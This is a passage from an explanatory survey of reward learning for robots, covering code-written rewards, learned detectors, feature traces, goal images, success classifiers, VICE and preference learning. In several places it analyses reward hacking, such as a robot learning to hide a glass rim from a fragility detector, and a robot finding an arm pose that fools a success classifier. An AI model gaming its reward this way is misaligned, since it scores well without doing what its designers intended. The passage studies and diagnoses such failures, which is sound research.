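The model receives the simulator's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. For a walking robot, the picture overlays successive poses in one image, and for a robot arm, the model gets four key frames. It then writes a set of features in Python. The system fits their weights by comparing the features' average totals in the demonstrations with those in the robot's own attempts:

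change in weights ∝ (feature totals in demonstrations) − (feature totals in robot's attempts)

Suppose the model has written features for items in the sink, minutes taken and load on the glass. The demonstrations average 3, 2 and 0, and the robot, which still uses the quick way, averages 3, 1 and 0.9. Subtracting the robot's averages from the demonstrations' gives 0, 1 and −0.9. The weight on minutes therefore rises and the weight on load falls, so the next policy will put less load on the glass and take more time. If the robot then averages three minutes, the difference for minutes becomes −1 and that weight comes back down.

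The system then returns both sets of totals to the vision-language model, which revises its features. But this check compares behaviours only through the features the model has already written. If none of them measures the load on the glass, a robot that takes two minutes and puts the pan on top of the glass gets the same totals as the demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues report that ELEMENTAL outperformed Eureka by 42.3% on average and did better on eight of the nine tasks. We get the same average if we count the robotic hand task, where Eureka produced no working reward, as a 100% improvement. Without that task, the average is about 35%. ELEMENTAL's average advantage was 41.3% across the original ant task and its three modified versions, and about 47% on the modified versions alone. ELEMENTAL took longer to run, at 168 minutes per task compared with 68 for Eureka. It also had five demonstrations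 per task, which Eureka lacked. These came from trained policies rather than from people.

It is less clear how much the pictures helped. When the robot had to open a cabinet, it scored 0.36 with the right pictures and 0 with no pictures or with pictures of random behaviour. The robotic hand scored 2.71 with the right pictures and 0.03 with none, but it still scored 2.33 with pictures of random behaviour, so most of the benefit in that task can't have come from seeing the demonstrated movement.

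Only the vision-language model receives images. The features it writes take the simulator's state variables as input. A picture of a wine glass may therefore prompt the model to add a term for gentle handling, but the finished reward can't use a picture of the next glass to determine whether it needs the same treatment.

### Precise about the wrong thing

Zhang and colleagues identify this dependence on variables as the main weakness of reward programs. If the variables leave out something important, they write, the program can be "precise with respect to its implementation" but out of line with the behaviour its designer had in mind. The quick clearing, for example, got its 5 points through correct arithmetic, even though it wasn't what the designer wanted.

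They add that writing rewards as code shifts much of the difficulty to splitting up the task, designing features and getting reliable values for the variables. As with the damage boundary, a better language model can improve the formula but can't supply the values that go into it.

### Getting the variables from video

One response is to compute the variables from camera images. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Pixels* with FLORA, a system that learns a reward program from five demonstrations without privileged information. A person or an object detector first marks the important things, such as the gripper, the object and the target, in one reference image. Existing vision software then finds the same things in later videos and tracks points on them in three dimensions. The reward program uses only how these points move relative to one another.

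GPT-4.1 writes the program's structure, and an optimisation algorithm tunes its constants, such as how close counts as touching. Three of the demonstrations are used for tuning and two for checking whether the program works on new examples. A good program should identify the current stage of the task and give higher values as a successful demonstration goes on. After each round, GPT-4.1 revises the best programs based on how they performed.

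The program's output is called a potential, φ, and estimates how far the task has advanced. It would be risky to pay the robot φ at every step. If holding a glass just above the sink has a potential of 0.9, then hovering there for 100 steps earns 90 points, which may be more than the robot would get for finishing. FLORA instead adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward R:

R′ = R + γ·φ(next state) − φ(current state)

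With γ = 1, carrying the glass to the sink earns 0.9 once, hovering earns nothing, and carrying the glass back loses 0.9. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a term of this form doesn't change which policy is best under R.

With this term alone, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment earns about the same total reward as one that never touched it, so it learns little from partial success. Xu and colleagues therefore add a bonus each time the robot reaches a new level of potential, and the robot keeps the bonus even if it later drops the object. They prove that the best policy still doesn't change, and conclude that the design eliminates reward hacking, in which a robot scores highly without doing what its designer wanted.

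The proof shows only that shaping preserves the optimal policies under R, which in these tasks is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. R itself can be wrong. If it counts a glass in the sink as a success even when a pan is on top of the glass, so does the shaped reward. The proof also assumes that the task runs indefinitely. In an episode that stops after a fixed number of steps, the final potential stays in the total, so a robot can gain reward by ending close to success.

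FLORA did very well as a practical tool. Xu and colleagues tested whether different rewards correctly ranked successful, partly successful and random attempts at eight simulated robot-arm tasks. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the simulator's own reward.

| Test conditions | FLORA | Best competing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same setting as the demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Objects and gripper moved by 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 |
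| Camera rotated by 30° | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Objects with new colours and sizes | 0.53 | 0.45 |

After 20 minutes of training with FLORA's reward, a real robot arm opened a box in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 for the strongest competitor, a neural network called ReWiND. On the hardest task, unscrewing a light bulb, FLORA's policy succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour of training, while the others never succeeded. FLORA's box-opening reward also worked for two boxes with new colours, textures and sizes, which the robot opened in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts after 30 minutes of training. With ReWiND's reward, it never opened either.

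One comparison replaced the program with a neural network that read the same motion data. The network tracked the course of successful attempts slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.97, but it was worse at ordering good and bad attempts, scoring 0.60 instead of 0.80. With only five successes to learn from, a flexible network can learn little more than that later moments should score higher. A program's rules seem to give more sensible scores to failures that weren't in the demonstrations.

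If a peg jams in a hole, the robot may need to pull it out a little before trying again, but FLORA's reward penalises this backward step. The tracker also loses accuracy when one object hides another. On one task, performance with moved objects collapsed when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the possible positions, or when all five demonstrations were noisy.

For fragility, the limit is more basic because the program's input doesn't show what an object is made of. FLORA works with new colours and textures because it discards appearance and keeps motion. A wine glass and a steel goblet of the same shape, moved along the same path, therefore give the program the same input. The program could still express part of what we mean by gentleness, such as lowering an object slowly, but it couldn't identify which objects needed it.

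### Calling a learned detector

A reward program can call a neural network for whatever it can't compute itself. The designer writes the rule in code, and a network trained on people's judgements supplies fragile(o), a number from 0 to 1 for object o.

In a vision-based or visual reward machine, a network detects events in each camera frame, such as whether the pan is in the sink, while the designer still specifies the states and rewards. Small errors can have large effects because the machine in the table has no rule for returning to an earlier state. Suppose the network wrongly detects the pan in the sink in 10% of frames, independently of one another, and the camera takes ten frames per second. The chance of at least one false detection within a second is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and a single one makes the machine give the reward and move to the next state. Requiring five detections in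 a row helps a lot, since the chance that five given frames are all wrong is 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't help if the errors come from a persistent reflection that looks like a pan.

Code as Reward, which David Venuto and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a large vision-language model mainly to write the reward program. The model uses images of the task to write code that checks for the task's stages, so it doesn't have to run at every step of training, which would be slow and expensive. Venuto and colleagues reported that the program's rewards could train policies more effectively than the sparse rewards that came with their test tasks. The method suits stages that simple code can recognise in an image, but someone still has to supply a test for fragility.

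To see what a detector's mistakes do to a robot's behaviour, suppose this program scores each item that the robot carries one metre to the sink:

```
def carry_reward(o, speed, seconds):
    reward = -0.1 * seconds
    if fragile(o) > 0.5:
        reward -= 2.5 * max(0, speed - 0.2)
    return reward
```

The robot can move at up to 1 m/s and sees the detector's score before it picks a speed. For the pan, only time matters, so it goes at full speed and gets a reward of −0.1. For the glass, full speed would give a reward of −2.1. The best speed is 0.2 m/s, which takes five seconds and gives −0.5.

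Now suppose the detector is wrong 10% of the time. The effect depends on which cases it gets wrong. In the table below, we assume that a glass breaks in 30% of carries at full speed and in 1% of carries at about 0.2 m/s.

| Detector's errors | Speed with glasses | Speed with pans | Glasses broken per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 |
| A random 10% of frames | 0.21 m/s | 0.63 m/s | About 1 |
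| 10% of glasses and 10% of pans | 0.20 m/s for 90, 1 m/s for 10 | 1 m/s for 90, 0.20 m/s for 10 | About 4 |
| Glasses whose rim the gripper hides (10% of views) | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 30 |

In the second row, the program runs the test on every frame and averages the penalty, and the robot can't predict which frames the test will get wrong. Glasses get 90% of the intended penalty and pans get 10%. The robot handles glasses almost exactly as before and wastes some time on pans.

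In the third row, the errors consistently affect particular objects, perhaps frosted glasses and shiny pans. Any glass that scores below the 0.5 cut-off, even at 0.49, gets no protection. Ten glasses travel at full speed and about three of them break, along with roughly one of the other 90.

The last row is the worst because the robot can choose when the error occurs. Before training, its gripper hid the rim in 10% of views, and the detector was wrong only in those. But a robot that always covers the rim scores −0.1 per glass instead of −0.5, so it will learn that grip by trial and error. The detector is then wrong about every glass, and the robot breaks as many as it would with no detector. A 10% error rate on a fixed set of photographs can't distinguish this case from the other two.

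The program still makes some of these problems easier to find and fix. If the robot breaks a glass at full speed and the logged fragility score is 0.31, the detector was wrong. If the score is 0.8, the penalty was too small or the policy hadn't learned to respond to it. A network that turned images straight into rewards would provide only a single number to inspect.

The designer can also change the cut-off without retraining the detector. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 might catch seven of the ten missed glasses but slow down another 30 pans in every 100. In the third case, breakages would fall from about 4 to about 2 per 100 glasses, and each of those 30 pans would take four seconds longer. An owner can use these figures to decide whether the change is worth it. The detector's 0.31 is harder to examine, because the program doesn't show whether it came from the frosted surface, the dim light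 or the gripper's position.

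## How can a person teach a robot one concept at a time?

A reward program can call a detector such as fragile(o), but someone first has to teach the detector what counts as fragile. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) argue that a person should teach the robot each feature that matters and only then show it how to weigh them. They argue against training one large network to learn the whole reward from a few good clearings, though that may seem simpler.

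### Why not learn everything from demonstrations?

Suppose the owner guides the robot's arm to carry a cup of coffee around a laptop. She wants to protect the laptop from spills, but she also happens to hold the cup upright the whole way. The demonstration fits both a reward for staying away from laptops and a reward for keeping cups upright. If the robot learns only the second reward and the laptop later sits on the direct route to the sink, the robot will carry the cup upright over the keyboard.

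More demonstrations would help only if they broke the coincidence, for example if she carried a tilted cup around the laptop. She is unlikely to think of this, because she doesn't know which explanation the robot has picked.

In their longer 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues explain why demonstrations are an inefficient way to teach features. A demonstration combines information about what matters with information about how much each thing matters, and the robot has to separate the two. Demonstrations also leave out most bad situations. A sensible person never demonstrates holding coffee over a laptop, so the robot gets no direct information about how bad that is. And a demonstration only suggests that the path as a whole was good, without ranking the moments along it.

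### Feature traces

Bobu and colleagues therefore ask for a different input, the feature trace. To teach the robot "over the laptop", the owner places the gripper directly above the middle of the laptop, starts recording, and moves the arm outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She only has to make sure that the property keeps getting weaker along the way, without giving any numbers. She then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

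Each recording is a sequence of states, and every earlier state should score higher than every later one. A recording of 50 states therefore gives 50·49/2 = 1,225 ordered pairs, and ten such recordings give 12,250. Because neighbouring states are almost identical, these pairs provide much less information than 12,250 separate judgements, but still far more than ten labels.

A neural network φ maps each state to one number. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between φ(s) and φ(s′) into P(s over s′), the probability that state s has more of the property than state s′.

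Ordered pairs alone leave a gap, because they only compare states within the same trace. The network could score one trace from 9 down to 5 and another from 3 down to 1. Both would be in the right order, but the end of the first trace, well clear of the laptop, would score higher than the start of the second, directly above it. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues assume that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value. Ten traces have 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, which gives 90 matched pairs. The full loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

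L = −Σ ln P(s over s′) − λ·Σ [ln P(s over s′) + ln P(s′ over s)]

where the first sum runs over the ordered pairs and the second over the matched pairs. For an ordered pair, the penalty shrinks as the earlier state pulls ahead. For a matched pair, it is smallest when the two scores are equal, at about 1.39, and rises to about 2.25 if they differ by 2. Since 12,250 ordered pairs would swamp 90 matched ones, Bobu and colleagues add each matched pair five times and set λ to 10.

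For some properties, a trace can't run from the maximum to the minimum. The person can then state a percentage, for example that the trace starts at 30% of the full range.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

The robot can also detect when it needs a new feature. Suppose its only feature is height above the table, and the owner shoves the arm hard to one side, away from the laptop. The shove happens to lower the arm by a centimetre. If she had wanted only that, a light downward push would have been enough. The robot compares her push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

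confidence ∝ 1 / (‖her push‖² − ‖smallest sufficient push‖²)

When the two differ a lot, the robot's confidence in its existing features falls below a threshold, and it stops and asks for traces. Once it has learned the new feature, it uses the original shove to set the feature's weight. This handles the case where the owner steers the pan away from the glass but the robot can interpret her only in terms of items and minutes, as long as she can then record traces for what she meant.

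### How well do traces work?

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint JACO robot arm. An expert taught it six features, including height above the table, whether a cup is upright, horizontal distance from a laptop, and a personal-space feature that keeps the arm further from a person's front than from their side. The researchers compared each learned feature with the intended formula at 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from any trace.

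Four traces were enough to teach height and laptop distance well. A feature for passing over or between two objects was harder to teach. The network learned only the feature's rough shape from 27 position values, but it learned the details when given only the nine that mattered.

The network learned the personal-space feature noticeably worse when it received both positions and orientations, and it also did worse on laptops in new places. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to coincidental correlations between the inputs, so teaching one feature at a time reduces the problem of rival explanations but doesn't remove it. For the main tests, they gave the network only positions or only orientations. An automatic method for choosing between them picked correctly about 85% of the time.

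Bobu and colleagues then compared complete rewards. The baseline was deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a network to learn the reward from demonstrations, on the assumption that people are exponentially more likely to choose paths with higher reward. They took care to give the baseline varied demonstrations and more data, averaging 61 states per demonstration compared with 31 per trace (the 2021 paper gives 39).

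| What the robot started with | Who recorded the traces | Learned reward compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All the features it needed but one | Expert, real arm | Closer to the true reward at every amount of data |
| All the features it needed but one | 12 novices, simulator | Closer to the true reward |
| No features | Expert, real arm | Closer with two or three features, similar in the end with one |
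| No features | 12 novices, simulator | No significant difference |

In the experts' tests with no starting features, the baseline got 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations for rewards with one, two or three features. The robot that learned from traces got up to 10 traces per feature and one, two or three demonstrations. Its reward was more accurate, but the evidence that it also behaved better is weaker. Across all three tasks, the difference in behaviour wasn't significant. It became significant when Bobu and colleagues left out the one-feature task, which they did after seeing the first result.

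The twelve novices had to drag a simulated arm with a mouse because the pandemic ruled out an in-person study. Each recorded ten traces for each of three features. Their features were much closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. A single imperfect feature still helped a robot that already had the others, but the advantage over the baseline disappeared when the robot had to build the whole reward from novice features. Bobu and colleagues suggest treating this last result with caution, since the baseline had expert demonstrations from the real arm. That is fair, but the novices had help as well. Experts supplied the corrections and demonstrations used to combine the novices' features. The novices also all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. An owner with only a vague sense that the robot is being rough would have a harder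 job.

Bobu and colleagues also doubt that traces suit every concept. Someone may want the robot to make them comfortable but not know how to move its arm from "comfortable" to "uncomfortable". Traces are also awkward for abrupt rules, such as a boundary the arm must never cross, because the property doesn't fade gradually.

### From a few labels to a camera

All of these features take the numerical positions of objects as input, but the robot in the kitchen doesn't have those positions. Its depth camera produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces it can see. Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, which Bobu and colleagues developed in 2021, uses a simulator to turn a concept defined on object positions into one defined on point clouds.

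To teach "near", a person looks at simulated scenes and labels each one 1 if the objects are near each other and 0 if they aren't. A small network learns to predict these labels from privileged information (the objects' poses and bounding boxes). It needs few labels because this input is short and closely related to the concept. The simulator then generates 80,000 random scenes, and the small network labels them all. Finally, a larger network learns to predict those labels from the point clouds a camera would have recorded. When deployed, the robot needs only the larger network.

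The first step works better if the system chooses which scenes to show the person, because random scenes may contain few positive examples. For instance, one object is rarely above another. For seven of the nine concepts that Bobu and colleagues tested, random scenes gave on average about one positive example for every twelve negative ones. The system therefore picks some scenes where the small network's score is close to 0.5 and makes others by slightly altering known positives. The person can also answer a few general questions, such as whether the size of the objects matters. If it doesn't, the system drops the boxes from the input.

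The nine concepts included "near", "above", "upright" and "in front of". After 500 labels, the point-cloud network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. A network trained directly on the human labels eventually reached about 70% on "near" and two versions of "above". On the other six, which depend on an object's shape and which way it faces, it did no better than guessing.

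When people arranged the scenes themselves instead of labelling ready-made ones, 200 examples were enough to reach 80%. But an expert needed 10 minutes to arrange 100 scenes and only 2 minutes to label 100. At those speeds, arranging 200 scenes takes 20 minutes and labelling 500 takes 10, so labelling is faster even though it needs more examples.

In a harder test, Bobu and colleagues used the concept as a goal. They took 1,000 scenes in which the concept was absent, searched for the object position that the network scored highest, and checked that position against the true formula. The positions were right more than half the time, while those from the directly trained network were right barely 10% of the time on several concepts. This is a big improvement, but a robot that misplaces the cup in up to half of its attempts would not be very useful in a kitchen.

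Bobu and colleagues also ran the method on a real Franka arm. A user picked a concept and two objects, and the robot searched for a good position, grasped one object and moved it there. It found good positions even for unfamiliar objects, although it sometimes knocked the two together because the concept didn't take collisions into account. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

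The "human" labels in the accuracy tests came from the formulas that defined the concepts. Flipping up to about 10% of these labels at random did limited damage, while flipping 25% did a lot. But Bobu and colleagues note that people may not make mistakes at random. Someone who always calls large objects "near" would teach the small network a consistent error, which the network would then copy into its 80,000 labels.

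### When people can't name the concept

Both methods require a person to pick out one concept and teach it. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *SIRL* that people can't always break down what they care about into separate concepts. They instead show a person three movements and ask which two are most alike. For example, two movements might keep the cup low and away from the laptop but take different routes, while a third follows almost the same route as one of them but passes over the laptop. The person will probably pair the first two.

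A network turns each movement into an embedding, and training pulls the chosen pair together and pushes the remaining movement away. With d for the squared distance between two embeddings, the penalty for movements A and B, which the person judged alike, and the odd one out, C, is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

With a margin α of 1 and d(A, B) = 0.5, the penalty is zero only when d(A, C) and d(B, C) are both at least 1.5. A reward for a particular person can then use the embedding as its features, and pairwise comparisons identify what that person prefers.

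This takes a lot of answers. In a simulated arm task with 2,037 input numbers per movement, an embedding trained on 100 queries did no better than an untrained network, while one trained on 1,000 beat all the alternatives. Untrained networks often did better than networks first trained on other people's preferences, which seem to have learned misleading features. In a study with ten people, who answered 100 queries each, the embedding predicted the true features twice as well as an untrained network did. It also led to more accurate rewards, including for people whose answers weren't used to train it, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to decide what counted as similar when two properties changed at once.

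### Saying what matters

The owner could also tell the robot to stay away from the laptop. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses such instructions to rule out wrong explanations of a demonstration. The robot's state consists of 19 numbers that describe the gripper's position and rotation and the locations of a table, a laptop and a person. The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks which numbers matter. During training, the system adds random noise to each of the others and penalises the reward network if its output changes. Under the instruction "stay away from the laptop", for example, it penalises the network if rotating the cup changes the reward, which discourages the mistaken explanation that the owner wants cups kept upright.

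Deleting the unmarked numbers is simpler but worked poorly with GPT-4o's choices, probably because the network can't recover a number that GPT-4o wrongly discarded. With the penalty, the network can still use that number if the demonstrations strongly support it. Hwang and colleagues report that their method needed up to 4.7 times less data than a method that received the same instructions but didn't use the penalty.

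People also give incomplete instructions. For an instruction like "stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the person was avoiding. It found the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Without this step, only 53% of the numbers that the language model marked as relevant were actually relevant. With it, 71% were, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start.

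Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real Franka arm. The researchers then used each learned reward to pick the best of a set of recorded movements and measured how far the choice fell short of the true best. With GPT-4o's markings, the shortfall was 44.8% smaller than the baseline's, and with perfect markings it was 59.4% smaller. Picking from recorded movements is an easier test than letting the robot search freely for movements that score well.

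Sometimes a feature matters only in certain situations, such as the angle of a cup that holds liquid near a laptop. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) handles this with a function that takes the feature and the full state and returns an adjusted value between 0 and 1. The reward's weights then only have to set the trade-offs between features. For the dining table, the basic feature could be the load on an item, and the adjusted value would be high only if the item was fragile. But the state would have to include which items were fragile.

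### Could any of this teach fragility?

To record a trace for fragility, the owner would have to move the robot gradually from a fragile situation to a sturdy one, but moving the arm doesn't change how fragile the glass is. If she lined up the glass, the cup and the pan and swept the gripper from one to the next, the network would probably learn that things on the left of the table are fragile, because it receives only positions. It would then be wrong if someone swapped the glass and the pan.

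Traces could teach a robot some of what makes handling gentle. Bobu and colleagues mention an owner who wants the robot to carry a favourite mug close to the table, so that it won't break if it slips. Height above the table is easy to trace, and so is grip force if the robot can measure it. But the same caution would apply to the pan unless the reward could depend on which object the robot was holding. Telling the robot to "be careful with the fragile ones" wouldn't solve this either, because GPT-4o can only mark numbers that exist, and none of the 19 describes what an object is made of.

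Bobu and colleagues suggest that Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping could extend to any concept for which the simulator has privileged information, such as an acceptable speed for moving objects. But poses, boxes and point clouds don't show what an object is made of, and neither do FLORA's tracked points. If a person labels a glass goblet 1 and a steel one of the same shape 0, the small network can do no better than score both at 0.5.

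One workaround is for a person to add the missing variable by hand, labelling each three-dimensional model in the simulator's library as fragile or sturdy. At 100 labels every two minutes, 500 models would take ten minutes. The label would then apply to the model in every scene, regardless of the camera angle or what stood in front of it. The larger network would need realistic colour images instead of bare point clouds to detect signs of the material.

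This would save less work for fragility than for "near". Every new arrangement of two objects is a new example of near or far, but 80,000 pictures of 500 objects still contain only 500 judgements about fragility. The network could learn to recognise all 500 objects from any angle and still misjudge one it hadn't seen before, such as a frosted glass.

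## How is a reward learned directly from images?

The simplest thing an owner can give a robot is a photograph of the finished job. She clears the table herself and photographs the sink with the pan, the cup and the glass in it. The more the robot's camera image looks like her photograph, the more reward it gets. She doesn't have to name a concept, guide the arm or know the positions of any objects.

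### Matching a goal image

A new tablecloth would distort a pixel-by-pixel comparison, so researchers convert both images into shorter lists of numbers and compare those. In 2016, Edwards and colleagues used a hand-designed conversion that divides each image into cells and records the directions in which brightness changes in each one. This keeps outlines and discards colour and texture. If D is the distance between the two lists, the reward is 1/e^D. A perfect match gives a reward of 1, a distance of 1 gives about 0.37, and a distance of 3 gives about 0.05.

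Edwards and colleagues tried this on video games. In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks with a ball, so the goal image was a black screen with no bricks left. In Flappy Bird, it was a picture of the bird between two pipes. In both games, the agent scored higher than one trained on a reward computed from the game's internal variables, although they suspected that the other agent's learning rate was badly tuned in Breakout. The image reward is always positive, so an agent earns some of it by keeping the game going, and they note that it may never try to finish.

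Later methods mostly use a neural network's embedding instead of hand-designed outlines. A common way to compare two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a1·b1 + a2·b2 + …) / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

Here, ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if no position has a nonzero entry in both. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which respond respectively to a dark background, a glass shape and a crack. The owner's goal image shows an intact glass on a dark table.

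| Image | Dark background | Glass shape | Crack | Similarity to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cracked glass, dark table | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Intact glass, white cloth | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |

This measure scores a cracked glass on the right table much higher than an intact one on the wrong cloth. For the crack to lower the similarity as much as the cloth does, its number would have to be about 6.7 instead of 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, usually without such clear meanings, but their similarity is computed the same way. A crack may cover 200 of an image's 307,200 pixels, and training a network to name objects does little to make it respond to the crack, because a cracked glass is still a glass.

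In *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) use a door to illustrate the same problem. A single target image doesn't show which parts of it matter, so the robot may give too much weight to how light and shadow change the door's colour and too little to whether the door is open.

One method learned a reward from several short videos instead of one image. Inception, a network already trained to classify photographs, turned each frame into more than a million numbers. An algorithm then cut each video into steps so that the frames within a step were as similar as possible, and a simple classifier learned to recognise each step. Combining the classifiers' outputs gives a progress reward, which rises as the task advances.

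With only 11 to 19 videos, the classifier could easily have relied on coincidences. In a pouring task, a method that selected 32 to 64 of the numbers worked well, but its accuracy fell to zero when it used 8,192 or more. A different type of classifier that used all of them did slightly better than the selective one. Sermanet and colleagues also trained a real robot to open a door, using a reward learned from videos of a person's hand opening it. As with the coffee cup and the laptop, extra demonstrations don't help if they all share the same coincidence, such as a dark table.

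Training can also determine which features an embedding responds to. In *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) trained one network on images of the agent's surroundings and another on images of goals in a different form, such as a hand sign for the colour of a room. The reward is the dot product of the two embeddings, and training pushes it to be at least 1 higher for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. On 5,000 new pairs, the reward picked out the right hand sign 98% of the time, compared with 34% for guessing. The surroundings were simple computer-generated mazes, but the same training could make an embedding respond to cracks, given matched and mismatched pictures of cracked and intact glasses.

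### Success classifiers

A goal image is also too specific. The owner doesn't care whether the cup ends up to the left or the right of the pan, but a robot that has to match her photograph must put it on the side shown there. A success classifier avoids this by learning from many images of finished and unfinished tasks. It outputs a probability p that the task is finished, and the reward is usually the natural logarithm of p. This is about −4.6 when p is 0.01, −0.7 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 1.

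A robot trained with a fixed classifier as its reward can learn to get a high score without doing the task. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot found an odd way of moving its arm that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0, even though the object was nowhere near the marker.

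None of the classifier's training images showed the arm in that position, so training had not lowered its output there. If one arm position in a thousand produces a wrongly high output, a test on 100 ordinary photographs will probably miss the problem, but a robot that tries 10,000 positions will come across about ten such positions. The robot then learns to use them, just as it learned to hide the glass's rim from the fragility detector. The designer could prevent this by photographing every possible kind of failure in advance, but that is impractical.

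### Using the robot's own attempts as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, let the robot supply the failures. Their method, VICE, starts with examples of success and an untrained policy, and then repeats three steps:

1. The robot acts, and the system records what it did.
2. The classifier trains to tell the success examples from the robot's recent attempts.
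3. The policy trains on the updated classifier's reward.

If the robot finds the odd arm position, pictures of it become failure examples in the next round of training. The classifier's output for those pictures then falls, which lowers the reward.

The method labels all the robot's attempts as failures, including those that succeed. This sounds self-defeating, but the comparison still works. With equal numbers of success examples and attempts, the best possible classifier outputs

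p = (share of success examples that look like this) / (that share + share of attempts that look like this)

An odd arm position that appears in 30% of the robot's attempts and in none of the success examples gets a reward of 0. A properly placed object that is equally common in both gets 0.5. Real success therefore still gets a higher reward than the odd arm position, so training does not push the robot back to that position.

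Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks and measured how far from the goal each policy ended up. The fixed classifier's examples of failure came from a robot that moved at random. The last column shows results for policies that received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
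| Four-legged "ant" walking to a goal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Robot arm pushing a cylinder | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it made almost no progress. On the last two tasks, training with VICE worked better than even training on the true success signal, probably because VICE's reward rises as the robot gets closer, while the true signal stays at zero until the robot arrives.

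Goals that should come true at least once also get a different reward from goals that should hold at every step. The drinking glass has to reach the sink once but stay intact the whole time. In one test, a simulated running robot came within 0.97 of a target when rewarded for being there at least once, but only within 2.01 when rewarded for being there at every step. Its average distance from the target was about the same in both cases.

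VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 success examples in these tests. An owner won't take 10,000 photographs of her sink, but with only a few examples, the classifier can memorise them and reject everything else, including real successes.

### Asking a person about the best-looking images

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced the number to 80 images by having a person give feedback during training. At regular intervals, the robot shows the person one image from its recent attempts, and the person says whether the task is finished.

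Singh and colleagues found that asking about the image with the highest success probability works better than asking about images where the classifier is unsure, because a robot exploits only images that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. If the robot puts the pan on top of the glass and the classifier scores the image 0.97, the owner will probably see that image and can label it a failure.

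In the combined method, an image is added to the success examples if the answer is "yes"; a "no" adds nothing because VICE already treats every attempt as a failure. The classifier is also trained on blends of two images, with a blend of 70% success and 30% failure labeled 0.7. Blending makes the classifier's output change gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1, which gives the robot some guidance before it succeeds.

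The method was tested on a real robot arm that saw only 84 by 84 pixel colour images. The percentages are success rates over ten attempts.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | Combined method | Questions without VICE | VICE without questions | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
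| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person labelled less than half a percent of the images the robot collected. Fixed classifiers failed every time, which is strong evidence against them. The results in the middle columns are less reliable. The researchers trained each method five times in simulation, and both partial methods varied a lot between runs, so the difference between 60% and 0% may be partly luck.

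The cloth task is the closest of the three to a perceptual concept, since the cloth had to lie without wrinkles. With a hand-written reward for the gripper's position, the robot failed because it moved the gripper straight to the right place without draping the cloth. The book task shows why a classifier can be better than a goal image, since the shelf had several empty slots and the robot usually chose the nearest.

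Wrinkles in a cloth are large, but cracks in a glass can be thin. A crack two pixels wide in a 640-pixel image would be about a quarter of a pixel wide after the image is shrunk to 84 pixels, so this classifier would have had little chance of learning that a cracked glass isn't a success.

### Comparing video clips

A picture of the finished sink also doesn't show how roughly the robot handled the glass, but a short video can. Christiano and colleagues trained agents from people's comparisons of short clips in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which mentions cleaning a table as a task whose reward is hard to write. Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for a person to score, so they trained a network to predict people's judgements and the agent to maximise the network's reward.

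As the agent practises, the system shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better one. The network gives every frame a reward and adds up the rewards within each clip. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the two totals into the probability that the person picks each clip. Suppose each clip has 30 frames, and the network gives 0.10 to each frame of a careful clip and 0.04 to each frame of a rough one. The totals are 3.0 and 1.2, so the network predicts an 86% chance that the person picks the careful clip. If she picks the rough one, training raises its total relative to the careful clip's. Meanwhile, the agent keeps practising with the latest version of the reward, and the system takes new clips from that practice.

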